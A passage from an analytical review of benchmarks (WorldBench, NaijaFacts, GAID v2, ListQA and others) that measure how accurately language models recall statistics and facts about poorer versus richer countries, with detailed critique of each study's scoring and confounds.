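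This is probably because a model that doesn't know a figure guesses something close to the one it has just seen, and Switzerland's output per worker is a fair guess for Denmark but a bad one for Niger. If so, the headline result overstates how much less the open models knew about poor countries. I think some of the gap is real, because the models still did worse on poor countries with Mali in the prompt, when any pull towards the example should have favoured those countries. The remaining gap of 0.067 is better evidence of a knowledge gap than the original 0.155, though easy answers such as 100% for electricity may account for some of it. The researchers did not run this check on the commercial models, which may have relied less on the example.

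### What retrieval changed

Cohere's model was the only one the study tested both with and without retrieval. With retrieval, its mean error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. That was the smallest gap of any model and no larger than the gap for random groups of countries.

This is one model from one company, and the questions suited retrieval unusually well. The World Bank publishes all these figures online, for Mali as well as for France, whereas a search for the name of a village militia may find nothing. Every model in the study, including this one, still had a regional gap of at least 0.1. An error of 0.231 is also large for a system that could look up the answer.

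Later tests suggest that access to documents may not be enough. In *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of the G7, seven large rich economies, as given in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The Conversable Economist blog post *StatGPT: the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) gives the results. ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the request within one conversation, and 17% of the time in separate conversations. When they loaded the publication, accuracy was 14%. Only five of the 25 requests included the document, so the drop from 17% to 14% means little. Still, having the right document did not help in this test, even though web text covers these countries well.

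Search can also lead a model to the wrong page. In February 2025 the World Bank asked several AI services for the youth unemployment rates of Indonesia and Thailand. According to the World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025), Google's AI gave three different answers within 15 minutes. One attributed a rate of 16.3% for Indonesia to the Bank, but that figure was not in the Bank's database, which had 13.1%. Perplexity took its figure for Thailand from a newspaper article.

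### Why some countries had larger errors

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the cause of the gaps but did not find it. For each model, they correlated countries' errors with the values of each statistic, then averaged the results over models. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. The correlation was −0.138 for population and −0.194 for GDP, so the models' errors were only slightly smaller for countries with larger populations or economies. The strongest correlation was −0.396, for output per worker.

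The weak correlations with population and GDP are less surprising than they look, because *WorldBench* appears to have used the raw figures, which are extremely uneven. India and China each have more than a billion people, while dozens of countries have fewer than a million. A straight-line correlation then depends heavily on a few very large countries. It would largely miss a pattern in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the error by the same amount, the kind of pattern Kandpal and colleagues found between the number of documents and accuracy. *TiEBe* (2025), which instead tests models on notable events in 23 regions, did find that accuracy correlated with GDP, human development and years of schooling.

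The World Bank publishes the same tables for every country, and the models often mention the Bank, which suggests that its data were in their training text. Yet the models were more accurate about France than about Mali. One explanation is that newspapers, textbooks and company reports repeat French unemployment figures far more often than Malian ones, and models learn from repetition. Moayeri and colleagues suspected that the availability of training data mattered a great deal, but they left the question to later work.

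In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) describe WorldBench's gaps as consistent with this explanation. They asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and had the right details. Among 16 of the models, the number of weights and the amount of scholarly work on the topic together accounted for 60% of the variation in accuracy. This makes frequency a more plausible cause of the country gaps, but the experiment did not compare countries.

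Some of the error may come from the statistics rather than the models. Nigeria's official unemployment rate went from 33.3% at the end of 2020 to 4.1% in early 2023 after the definition of unemployment changed, according to a World Bank blog post. While 33.3% was still the latest national figure, the World Bank listed 5.8%, according to The Outlier's *Which African country has the highest unemployment rate*. A model that answered 33.3% would have an error of 0.83 against the Bank's number, even though it had correctly recalled an official figure. Unemployment was one of the three statistics with the most pronounced gaps, along with carbon dioxide emissions and renewable energy. If such discrepancies are more common for poorer countries, the study overstates how little the models knew about them.

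### Invented citations and inconsistent answers

Some models cited a source even though the prompt asked only for a number. Of these replies, 650 cited the World Bank, so the researchers could check the claim directly. Those 650 replies had a mean error of 0.465, and replies with citations were no more accurate than those without.

"Invented" may be slightly too strong for some of them. One reply had an error of 0.383 against the figure for the year it cited but only about 0.04 against the following year's, so the model may have reproduced a real figure with the wrong date. Another was off by almost exactly a factor of ten, which can result from a single misplaced digit. Either way, a mention of the World Bank was no sign to the reader that the number was right, and a judge that gave extra credit for naming a respectable source would have been rewarding something that didn't indicate accuracy.

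A model that gives a different answer each time is probably guessing, so inconsistency may be a warning sign. The researchers asked each question five times and measured the correlation between how much the answers varied and how wrong they were. It was 0.749 for population, 0.653 for electricity access, between 0.3 and 0.4 for most of the other statistics, and about zero for output per worker. A correlation of 0.35 means that variation in the answers accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in error.

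Consistency across repeated answers is too weak a signal for a monitor to rely on when deciding which cases to escalate. A model can be wrong in the same way every time, for example by always giving a figure typical of the region, so repeated questions would catch random guessing but miss this kind of error.

### Whether exact figures are a fair test

Moayeri and colleagues answer the obvious objection that language models aren't databases and shouldn't be asked for a maternal mortality rate. They argue that the task is feasible, citing errors as low as 0.036 for population and 0.058 for electricity access. The population result is good evidence, but the electricity result is weaker because the right answer for so many countries is 100%. Moayeri and colleagues also argue that people will ask models for such figures whatever developers advise, which is hard to dispute.

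The researchers' main reply is that the benchmark is meant to compare countries, so it doesn't matter if exact figures are hard to recall, as long as they are equally hard for every country. That defence would be sufficient if the condition held, but electricity access, Nigerian unemployment and the effect of replacing Switzerland with Mali are all reasons to doubt that it does. The order of the income groups survived every variation they tried, so I think the study establishes that these models answered less accurately about poor countries. It is much less certain how much of that was due to missing knowledge.

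A model can also store more accurate information than it gives in its answers. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) trained a simple statistical formula to estimate figures such as a county's unemployment rate from the numbers inside a model's layers. The formula's estimates were more accurate than the model's written answers.

Querying an official database is a better way to get the actual figure than asking a more knowledgeable model. In the IMF system that Tebrake and colleagues describe, the language model only translates a question into a query, and the database returns the published number. A fact-checking monitor could use the same method when a post makes a claim about a standard statistic.

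Without such a lookup, the monitor has to compare the claim with its own estimate. Suppose a post says that unemployment in a country is 12% when the true figure is 8%. By the study's formula, the claim has an error of 0.33. A monitor whose own estimates are typically off by 0.46 has little basis for rejecting it, while one whose estimates are off by 0.05 could flag it easily. WorldBench tested factual recall and didn't ask models to judge claims, so this is an inference from its results.

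## NaijaFacts: separating ignorance of a country from weakness in its languages

WorldBench's questions were all in English. A Nigerian may well ask a model about Nigeria in Hausa or Yorùbá, and if the answer is wrong, the model may lack the fact or may handle the language badly. Afolabi and colleagues, of Amazon Web Services and Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria, designed NaijaFacts to measure these two problems separately. It was published in November 2026 and is the most recent measurement of this kind.

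Earlier studies also varied both the country and the language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) put about 800 questions to 14 models in 13 languages, such as which country Mumbai is in. Llama-3-70B, the most accurate model, got 2.4% wrong when the question was in the language associated with the country and 9.9% wrong in other languages. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee et al., 2025) covered the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries in seven languages, and its models often did better in English than in the country's main language. In both studies, the questions about one country concerned different people and places from those about another, so some countries may have had easier questions, whereas NaijaFacts asks the same questions about each country.

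### One hundred questions in fifteen versions

Native speakers of four Nigerian languages (Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws heavily on English), with expertise in statistics, wrote 100 questions about Nigeria's population, its health and how it collects statistics. The same team translated the questions into English. The researchers then replaced Nigeria with the United Kingdom or the United States, using a close equivalent where a plain substitution would have sounded odd. With five languages and three countries, each question has fifteen versions, so each model answered 1,500 items.

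The Nigerian answers come from official statistics. For the other two countries, an AI research assistant looked up the official figures and the native speakers checked them.

Six of the eight models are large and general-purpose: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 from the United States, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 from China. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, are small open models adapted to African languages. The models had to give only the answer, in the language of the question. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each answer matched the official one, accepting near-identical figures such as 89% for 88.9%. NaijaFacts counted refusals as wrong, whereas WorldBench excluded them. If the models refused questions about Nigeria more often, some of the measured gap reflects caution.

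The table shows the average accuracy of the eight models. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, is the Nigerian score as a share of the British one.

| Language of the question | Nigeria | UK | US | Nigeria as share of UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.1% | 49.2% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Pidgin | 17.5% | 44.9% | 44.2% | 39% |
| Hausa | 15.1% | 35.2% | 35.1% | 43% |
| Igbo | 13.2% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39% |
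| Yorùbá | 11.2% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 41% |

Each row covers one language, so differences along it reflect the knowledge effect. In English, accuracy is about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the UK or the US. Comparing languages within a country's column isolates the language effect. Between English and Yorùbá, accuracy drops by 9 points on Nigeria, 22 on the UK and 24 on the US.

One question, about the age range of women interviewed for a 2024 Nigerian health survey, isolates the effect of language. All eight models correctly answered 15 to 49 in English, while seven did so in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá.

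Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge effect dominates, because 30 points is more than three times 9. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since a score that starts at 20% cannot fall by more than 20 points. In proportional terms, the English score falls by 59% from the UK to Nigeria, and each country's score falls by 44–47% from English to Yorùbá. The knowledge effect is still larger, but by much less than threefold.

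NaijaFacts also reports that the gap between countries shrinks from 30 points in English to 16 in Yorùbá, and attributes this to the fact that a model's weakness in a language can only stop it from recalling facts it knows. The last column of the table shows that in every language, the models answer about 40% as many questions correctly for Nigeria as for the UK. Country and language each seem to reduce the number of correct answers by a roughly fixed proportion, and the models score lowest on Yorùbá questions about Nigeria because both reductions apply.

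The ratio does not rise in Nigerian languages, as it should if those languages gave the models special access to facts about Nigeria. *The Masked Advantage* did find such access in 13 other languages, from Chinese to Telugu, but it measured accuracy on an odds-based scale. In NaijaFacts, switching from English to Yorùbá cuts the odds of a correct answer by about half for Nigeria and by 61–64% for the UK and US. Yorùbá may therefore have a small hidden advantage for questions about Nigeria, but one far too small to make it a better language than English for asking them.

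### The strongest models lose little to language

The averages combine models that behave very differently. These are the scores on the Nigerian questions:

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
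| Qwen3 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| N-ATLaS | 15% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 11% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 5% |

The highest score is 31%, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo, three points above its score in English. With 100 questions, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 lose 14% to 35% of their English accuracy in Yorùbá, while Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lose 67% to 88%. The contrast is clearer on the British and American questions, because the models have learned more of the answers. On these questions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 score about as well in the four Nigerian languages as in English, from 6 points lower to 3 points higher, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lose about two-thirds of their accuracy.

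In English, the three strongest models score 66–79% on the UK and US but 28–29% on Nigeria, a gap of at least 37 points. This supports the researchers' conclusion better than the averages do, because the language effect is mostly gone in the best models while their knowledge gap is wider than average.

Training on Nigerian languages did not close the gap. N-ATLaS's developers trained it on roughly 200,000 practice examples in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Their human raters preferred its Igbo to its Yorùbá, but its factual accuracy was lowest in Igbo. Both adapted models have only 8 billion weights, so these results are weak evidence of what the same training would do for a large model.

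A model's country of origin made no clear difference either. American developers' models did not consistently do better on the US than on the UK. Their US scores minus their UK scores were +1, −8 and +7 points. The study has no questions about France or China, so it could not make the same comparison for the other developers' models.

### Whether the facts are really missing

A model might understand a Yorùbá question and know the answer but fail to write it in Yorùbá. To check for this, Afolabi and colleagues asked the Nigerian questions again in each Nigerian language but requested the answers in English. Average accuracy barely changed, rising by 1.9 points in Yorùbá and 0.5 in Pidgin and falling by 0.9 in Hausa and 0.2 in Igbo.

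This rules out trouble with expression as a major cause. In the researchers' own grid, the models got 20% right when both question and answer were in English, but only about 13% when the question was in Yorùbá and the answer in English. They must have known some facts that a Yorùbá question did not bring out, either because they misunderstood the question or because the Yorùbá words were a poor cue for a fact learned in English. These results contradict the researchers' stronger claim that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it.

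A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored when everything is in English, as Calderon and colleagues showed with facts from Wikipedia. NaijaFacts told its models to give no explanation, which discourages the visible reasoning that often helps them recall such facts. The models may therefore have stored some of the facts needed for the 80% of Nigerian questions they got wrong in English.

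*INCLUDE-2.0* sets a stricter standard for missing knowledge by testing models in both English and the local language. Its exam questions offer four options, so a model only has to recognise the answer. On 13.6% of the regional questions, 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these failures. The exams differ between countries in subject and difficulty, so *INCLUDE-2.0* warns against comparing countries. The result still supports the view that some of the facts models get wrong about Nigeria are absent from their weights.

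Claude Opus 5 was the only judge in NaijaFacts, and it graded its own answers as well as the other models', with no human check. The experiment with English answers gives some evidence that it did not often misread correct answers in Yorùbá, because accuracy barely rose when the answers were in English. There is also no obvious sign that it favoured its own answers, since it scored the same as GPT-5.6 on the Nigerian questions in English. Both checks are indirect, and it would be better to have Nigerian statisticians grade a sample.

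### One survey supplied most of the Nigerian answers

Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single household survey. Interviewers spoke to 39,050 women between December 2023 and May 2024, according to the DHS Program's summary of the results, *2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey*. The main figures came out in October 2024 in the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-24* (2024), and the full report, *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), followed in October 2025.

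Some of the models are unlikely to have learned these figures. N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1 are both adaptations of Llama 3 8B, whose training text, according to Meta, ends in March 2023, nine months before the interviews began. They could have learned the survey's results only during the later adaptation. The version of Qwen3 in the study has a July 2025 date in its name, so its training text may have included the early figures but not the full report. For the newest models, the report may appear only near the end of the period their training text covers, and with little repetition. Many of the British and American answers are also recent, but some come from censuses in 2020 and 2021, which journalists and researchers have had years to quote.

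A model may also know an older figure. Nigeria's fertility rate has fallen over the years, to 4.8 children per woman in the new survey. A model that gave the rate from an earlier survey would be marked wrong, even though it had learned something real about Nigeria.

Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models do no better on older facts. They got 9.2% right on questions about the 2006 census and 8.6% on the new survey. But only three questions concern that census. Eight models answered each of them in five languages, so 9.2% is 11 correct answers out of 120. One example in the paper is how many population classifications the 2006 census used (eight). Few people would know that no matter how old the census was, so the question is a poor test of whether time helps models learn Nigerian facts.

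The study gives too little attention to the 8.6% figure. Eleven of the Nigerian questions are about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR stands for (total fertility rate), and the models got 59.8% of these right. The published averages imply that those eleven questions produced more than two-fifths of all the correct answers about Nigeria. The models got very few of the questions about the survey's own findings right, and those make up most of the test.

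Some British and American questions may also be easier to guess, as WorldBench's electricity questions were. Eight of the UK answers and nine of the US ones come from an international database on water and sanitation, which nearly everyone in those countries has. Even if the models guessed all of these answers correctly and missed every Nigerian equivalent, this would explain no more than 8 or 9 of the 30 points.

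Afolabi and colleagues also infer that a country's prominence online cannot explain the Nigerian gap, because the models score about the same on the US and the UK even though the US is far more prominent. That would follow if accuracy kept rising with coverage, but accuracy may level off once a figure has appeared often enough. If the US and the UK are both past that point and Nigeria is far below it, prominence could account for the entire gap. Adding countries with intermediate coverage, such as Poland or Kenya, would test this. The experiments with training text also suggest that a country's overall prominence matters less than how often the particular fact appears in the text.

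The gap remains despite all of these objections. Timing is the most serious one because it changes what the gap means. Some models did badly on Nigeria partly because the test questions were about a survey that had little or no chance of being in their training data.

### All 54 African countries

To find out whether Nigeria is unusual, the researchers wrote another 6,689 questions covering every African country, with 118 to 125 per country. They tested only Claude Opus 5, only in English, and Claude Opus 5 again graded the answers. Software took the statistics directly from the World Bank and DHS Program databases, which avoids copying errors.

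Claude Opus 5 answered 95.8% of culture questions and 97.7% of politics questions correctly, but only 26.0% of statistics questions. Its overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco, with Nigeria at 36.0%. These scores understate how much its accuracy on statistics varies between countries, because about a fifth of the questions are easy ones on culture and politics. If the model got 97% of those right for every country, its accuracy on statistics would be roughly 12% for Chad and 49% for Morocco.

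Low accuracy on statistics is therefore common across Africa. The extension cannot show whether accuracy is lower there than elsewhere, because it has no matching questions about the UK, the US or any other country outside Africa. Afolabi and colleagues say that accuracy on comparable facts is higher for the UK and US sets than for every African country, but those scores come from two different tests. WorldBench is better evidence because it tested its models on the same indicators for nearly every country, though those models are old.

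The high scores on culture and politics also need careful interpretation, because those questions cover prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, and a capital is much easier to get exactly right than a mortality rate. The gap in scores could come from how well known the facts are, the type of answer or both. The researchers acknowledge the same problem in the Nigerian set, where only the eleven questions about the statistical system have answers that are not numbers.

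### Numbers and PDF tables

Models struggle with local numbers in the United States too. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 model configurations on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. The narrative questions came from local news articles and local Reddit forums. The numerical ones came from the census and similar sources, and included median household income and how much cropland farmers fertilise. The best score was 56.8% on narrative questions and 15.5% on numerical ones.

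Both scores came from models that could search the web. Without search, the best scores were 52.5% and 12.8%. The scoring was also stricter for numbers, which had to be within 2% of the true value (between 7.84% and 8.16% for an unemployment rate of 8%), while a judge model graded the narrative answers for meaning. The size of the difference therefore depends partly on how much error Gao and colleagues allowed.

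LocalBench makes the 26% for African statistics less surprising, since even the best-covered country has many figures that models can't recall. But it doesn't explain the Nigerian gap in the main study, where the models answered the same kinds of numerical question much better for the UK and the US.

Afolabi and colleagues think the format of the statistics is to blame. The figures are public, but they are in tables inside PDF reports, and a pretraining corpus consists mostly of ordinary prose. A number could therefore be freely available online and still barely present in what a model learns. This explanation is untested, because none of their experiments compares figures in tables with figures in sentences.

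Some evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that PDFs explain the gap between countries. Journalists turn the best-known figures into prose. Voice of Nigeria's *Nigeria's fertility rate drop to 4.8 children per woman*, a report by the state broadcaster, gives the national rate in its opening sentence and then the rates for rural women (5.6) and urban women (3.9). The statistics in the 54-country extension are also available in online databases, not only in PDFs, and British and American statistical offices publish tables too. The format could explain the gap only if other writers repeated British figures in prose far more often than Nigerian ones. That is plausible, but the explanation would then be mainly about repetition, with PDFs as one reason Nigerian figures are repeated less.

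As a first test with this data, researchers could search the news for each of the 81 survey answers and check whether the models did better on those that had appeared in articles. For a stronger test, they could train two copies of a model, one on the tables and one on the same numbers written as sentences.

The researchers' preferred remedy is retrieval from official tables. This doesn't depend on why the model gets facts wrong, but the model still needs the right document. In LocalBench, web search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on numerical questions from 6.2% to 15.5% but lowered it on narrative questions from 47.0% to 35.6%.

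### Everyday culture in fifteen African languages

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that language is the bigger problem. Native speakers in 12 African countries wrote about 7,500 question-answer pairs on culturally relevant images, around 500 for most of the 15 languages, with parallel versions in English. In the main text-based test, a model saw the image and chose among four answers.

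To measure how well the models handled the languages themselves, Tonja and colleagues added two tests without African cultural content. AfriXNLI asks how two sentences are logically related, and AfriMMLU covers general knowledge. On AfriXNLI, the models lost 13 to 47 points when the text was in an African language instead of English. On the cultural questions, they lost 2 to 20. The researchers call the first drop a gap in language understanding and the second a gap in cultural knowledge, and conclude that language is the main limitation.

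However, both figures measure a language effect, the accuracy a model loses when it moves from English to an African language. The second measures it on cultural questions. Afri-MCQA has no questions about countries outside Africa, so it has no counterpart to the rows of the NaijaFacts grid. Its closest measure of a knowledge effect is the error rate in English, which was 21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45–50% for the four small open models. In every case, this was larger than the loss from changing language. Some of these errors will have come from misreading an image, and lucky guesses will have hidden others. Even so, the results do not show that language is the larger problem.

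Afolabi and colleagues accept the contrast and explain it by subject, saying that models know everyday culture well and official statistics badly. Afri-MCQA only partly supports the claim about culture. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79% right when it could choose from four answers but only 38% when it had to produce its own. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, scored 96% on culture in the 54-country test, but the facts tested were as prominent as national landmarks, so the score is weak evidence that models know what people cook or wear.

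Which language works best does seem to depend on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 2.4 points on the cultural questions when they were in an African language, compared with 10.5 on AfriMMLU. In INCLUDE-2.0, the four leading commercial models were 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurate on regional questions in the original language than in English, although errors in the machine translations into English may explain part of that gap. NaijaFacts shows no such benefit from asking in Nigerian languages. This may be because people discuss food and customs in Hausa or Yorùbá, while the DHS Program published Nigeria's health survey in English.

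All of these studies tested factual recall or recognition, and none tested a monitor. If the pattern carries over to monitors, translating a Hausa post into English would help a monitor based on one of the weaker models to read it, but would not supply a statistic missing from the model's knowledge. For one of the strongest models, translation might make things worse by removing the local words that help it recognise a custom.

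## Studies in which poorer regions did not score worse

WorldBench and NaijaFacts both found that models answered less accurately about poorer countries. Three other studies from 2026 don't fit that pattern. In two, models scored higher on questions about Africa than on questions about Europe. In the third, they did well on South America but badly on Africa and on an Asian group that includes Japan.

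### Four open models on AI statistics

Hung's benchmark tests models on how countries develop and regulate AI, for example how many AI papers their researchers published and how many AI laws they passed. The true values come from version 2 of the Global AI Dataset (GAID v2), which Hung also compiled from 11 international sources. Hung chose 18 of its 24,453 indicators and six years between 2010 and 2023, which gave about 2,990 observations, each a combination of a country, an indicator and a year. The models' training text covers all six years, which avoids the timing problem in NaijaFacts.

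The four models were Llama 4 Maverick from the United States, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 from China. Each received every question in three wordings, for a total of 35,880 answers. A program counted a number as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. It counted almost all other numbers as "confident fabrications", whether they were off by 11% or by a factor of 50.

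The models got 27.4% of the answers right. They did best on Africa, with 35.1%, followed by the Americas (30.2%), Asia (28.1%), Europe (24.4%) and Oceania (23.5%). Hung also divided countries by income into a Global North and a Global South, and all four models did better on the South. Mistral Large 3, the most accurate, got 44.5% right for the South and 29.7% for the North.

In a regression that adjusted for the model, the year and the theme of the question, Africa also had the lowest odds of fabrication, followed by the Americas and Asia, and Europe and Oceania did not differ significantly. The odds for Africa were 0.52 times those for Europe (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.71). If 75% of a model's answers about Europe were fabrications, this ratio would mean about 61% for Africa.

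### Refusals

In the basic prompt, Hung asked for a number "if the information is available to you", so the models could decline. They did so in less than 0.1% of their answers, or fewer than 36 times. Refusals were therefore too rare to show users which countries a model knew little about.

An earlier audit had a very different result. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model, for eight AI statistics on each of 213 countries and territories. Of its 1,704 replies, 44.0% were explicit refusals, and another 43.8% were general remarks about the country's technology sector or suggestions of where to look, without the figure. Only 11.4% gave a number or fact, and Hung did not check whether these were right.

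The audit takes the refusals as evidence that the model knew less about the Global South. Of the 30 countries and territories with the highest refusal rates, ten are in Sub-Saharan Africa and none are in Western Europe or East Asia. However, Sub-Saharan Africa has nearly a quarter of the world's countries and territories, so about seven of the 30 would come from there by chance. Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia are also on the list. Each country had only eight questions, so one refusal changes its rate by 12.5 percentage points. Angola is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most factual answers.

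A bigger problem is that the audit asked for 2025 figures, although the model's training text ended in March 2023. Refusing was the right response for every country, including France. Hung acknowledges this flaw and corrects it in the newer benchmark. Hung also suggests that large models refuse less than small ones, but the two studies asked about different years and worded their questions differently, so they can't show that model size caused the difference in refusals.

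How a study scores refusals can decide which country scores higher. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about each of two countries. It gets 40 right and 60 wrong for country A, and for country B it gets 30 right, gets 30 wrong and refuses 40. If refusals count as wrong, A leads by 40% to 30%. If the study drops them, as WorldBench did, B leads by 50% to 40%. If the study counts only wrong answers, B has half as many as A. Refusals were too rare in the GAID v2 benchmark for their scoring to explain its result.

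### What a 10% margin does to small numbers

Hung does not conclude that the models know more about Africa, and offers two other explanations. One is that the 10% margin favours small numbers, which are common in poorer countries' counts of papers and patents. In Hung's example, a model's answer of 40 papers for a low-income country that published 44 counts as correct, while its answer of 12,000 for the United States, which published 15,000, counts as wrong.

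The example compares errors of different sizes, since the first answer is 9% too low and the second is 20% too low. The program would have accepted an answer of 13,600 for the United States, which is also about 9% too low, and rejected an answer of 35 for the low-income country, which is 20% too low.

A proportional rule does not in itself favour small values. WorldBench also measured errors in proportion to the true value, and the models it tested did worst on Sub-Saharan Africa. For percentages, such a rule accepts a wider range of answers when the true value is high. If the true figure is 80%, any answer from 72% to 88% counts as correct, but if it is 20%, only answers from 18% to 22% do.

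Very small whole numbers are different because there are so few to choose from. The table shows how often a model would be right if its estimate of a count could be off by up to a factor of two, with every proportional error in that range equally likely, and it rounded the estimate to a whole number.

| True value | Answers that count as correct | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 79% |
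| 2 | 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 8 | 9% |
| 44 | 40 to 48 | 15% |
| 15,000 | 13,500 to 16,500 | 14% |

With the same vague knowledge, the model is right more than five times as often when the true value is 1 as when it is 15,000. This advantage disappears by the time the true value reaches 5. A true value of 8 is harder to get right than 15,000, because 7 and 9 are both more than 10% off.

A zero is easier still, since a model can guess it without knowing anything about the country. Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition of AI Index* (2023) reports that only 31 of 127 countries had passed an AI-related bill since 2016. A model that always answered zero would have been right for at least three-quarters of those countries in any of those years. Many countries also had no mentions of AI in parliament. Stanford HAI's *AI Index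 Report 2024 Chapter7* (2024) found mentions in 49 countries in 2023, out of 80 searched according to the AI Index's *Policy and Governance*. Hung does not explain how the program scored answers when the true value was zero, which makes the 10% margin zero too.

Yes-or-no questions are also easy to guess. One of Hung's indicators is whether a country has published a national AI strategy, and random guessing would get about half of those answers right. This indicator and the number of AI bills make up the Regulation theme, on which the models were most accurate (42.2%).

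AI bills account for only 124 of the 2,990 observations, so they alone can't explain much of the reversal. Papers and patents account for up to 1,374. If many of the African counts are between 0 and 4, lucky guesses could explain a good part of Africa's lead. Hung could test this by leaving out every true value below 10 and comparing the regions again.

### Different indicators for different countries

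Hung's other explanation is that the models were asked different questions about rich and poor countries. The two hardest indicators measure the computing power used to train a country's AI models and the number of weights in those models. Few countries outside the rich world have data on either, and the tested models got only 1.8% of these questions right.

But these two indicators can't be the main cause. They account for 342 of each model's 8,970 answers, and dropping them would raise overall accuracy only from 27.4% to 28.4%. They also make up their own theme, Safety, and Africa still did much better than Europe in the regression, which adjusted for theme.

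Differences in the other indicators are a more likely cause. Ten of the 18 have data for 36 countries or fewer. They include the share of computer science graduates who are women, the share of businesses that suffered a security breach, and the share of people made nervous by AI products. The security breach figures come mainly from European countries. So most questions about African countries must have come from the other eight indicators, such as papers, patents, AI bills and a World Bank index of digital government that covers 198 countries.

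Adjusting for theme only partly corrects for this, because indicators in the same theme can cover very different numbers of countries. The Adoption theme, for example, contains both the World Bank index and the share of businesses that analyse big data, which is available for 34 countries.

Differences in question difficulty could reverse a result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model answers 70% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones correctly for Europe, and 60% and 5% for Africa, so it knows more about Europe at both levels of difficulty. If 20% of the European questions and 60% of the African questions are easy, the model scores 22% on Europe and 38% on Africa.

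Hung would need to compare African and European countries on one indicator at a time to rule this out. The paper instead looks for common patterns in a grid of 177 countries and 18 indicators, and finds no single divide between North and South. According to the paper's coverage figures, at most 42% of the grid's cells contain data, so the result depends heavily on how the analysis treats the empty ones.

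### A French quiz site

*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, July 2026) tested everyday knowledge, and models also scored higher on questions about Africa than on questions about Europe. Mosolova and Seddah gave 30 open models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights 8,640 French multiple-choice questions from OpenQuizzDB, a free quiz site. Another language model labelled each question with the most closely related continent. Two people checked 100 of these labels and found 92% accurate.

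All but one of the 30 models scored higher on questions about Africa than on questions about Europe. The averages were about 58% and 51%, and random guessing would give 25%. Only 341 questions were about Africa, compared with 4,288 about Europe, so each model's Africa score has a margin of error of about five points. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same 341 questions, and an easy set would have raised every model's score.

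Mosolova and Seddah think the African questions were easy. They include well-known subjects such as Ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European questions include French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians. The results by subject support this explanation. Across all continents, the models averaged 69% on history and 63% on geography, but only 47% on food and 50% on people. "Cheeses of France" was among the six hardest topics for the models, and "Cities of the world" was among the six easiest.

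This difference probably comes from who wrote the questions and for whom. Someone writing a quiz for French players has to pick African subjects that those players may have heard of, and encyclopedias cover such subjects well. The same writer can ask much more obscure questions about France. Five French speakers (four from France and one from Belgium) did better than the models on the six hardest topics, so these questions weren't unreasonable for the intended players. A quiz site in Lagos might well produce the opposite result, because it could ask about minor Nigerian comedians but would have to choose well-known French subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower.

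### Lists from Wikipedia tables

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, October 2026) contains 9,045 English questions whose answers are lists, such as the films that won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. A model's score combines the share of its listed items that are correct with the share of all correct items that it listed. Without reasoning first, the best of the 34 models, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons before it answers, scored 60.7%.

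The models did best on South America, North America and Europe, and worst on Africa and Asia. Africa's low score is typical, but South America's result shows that the ranking doesn't simply follow income.

The regional scores are based on very few countries. About 78% of the questions are about the United States, and another 15 countries have around 120 questions each. Of South America's 180 questions, 120 are about Brazil. Of Africa's 285, 240 are about South Africa and Egypt, and three are about Nigeria. The South American score therefore mostly measures knowledge of Brazil, and the African score gives almost no evidence of knowledge about most of the continent.

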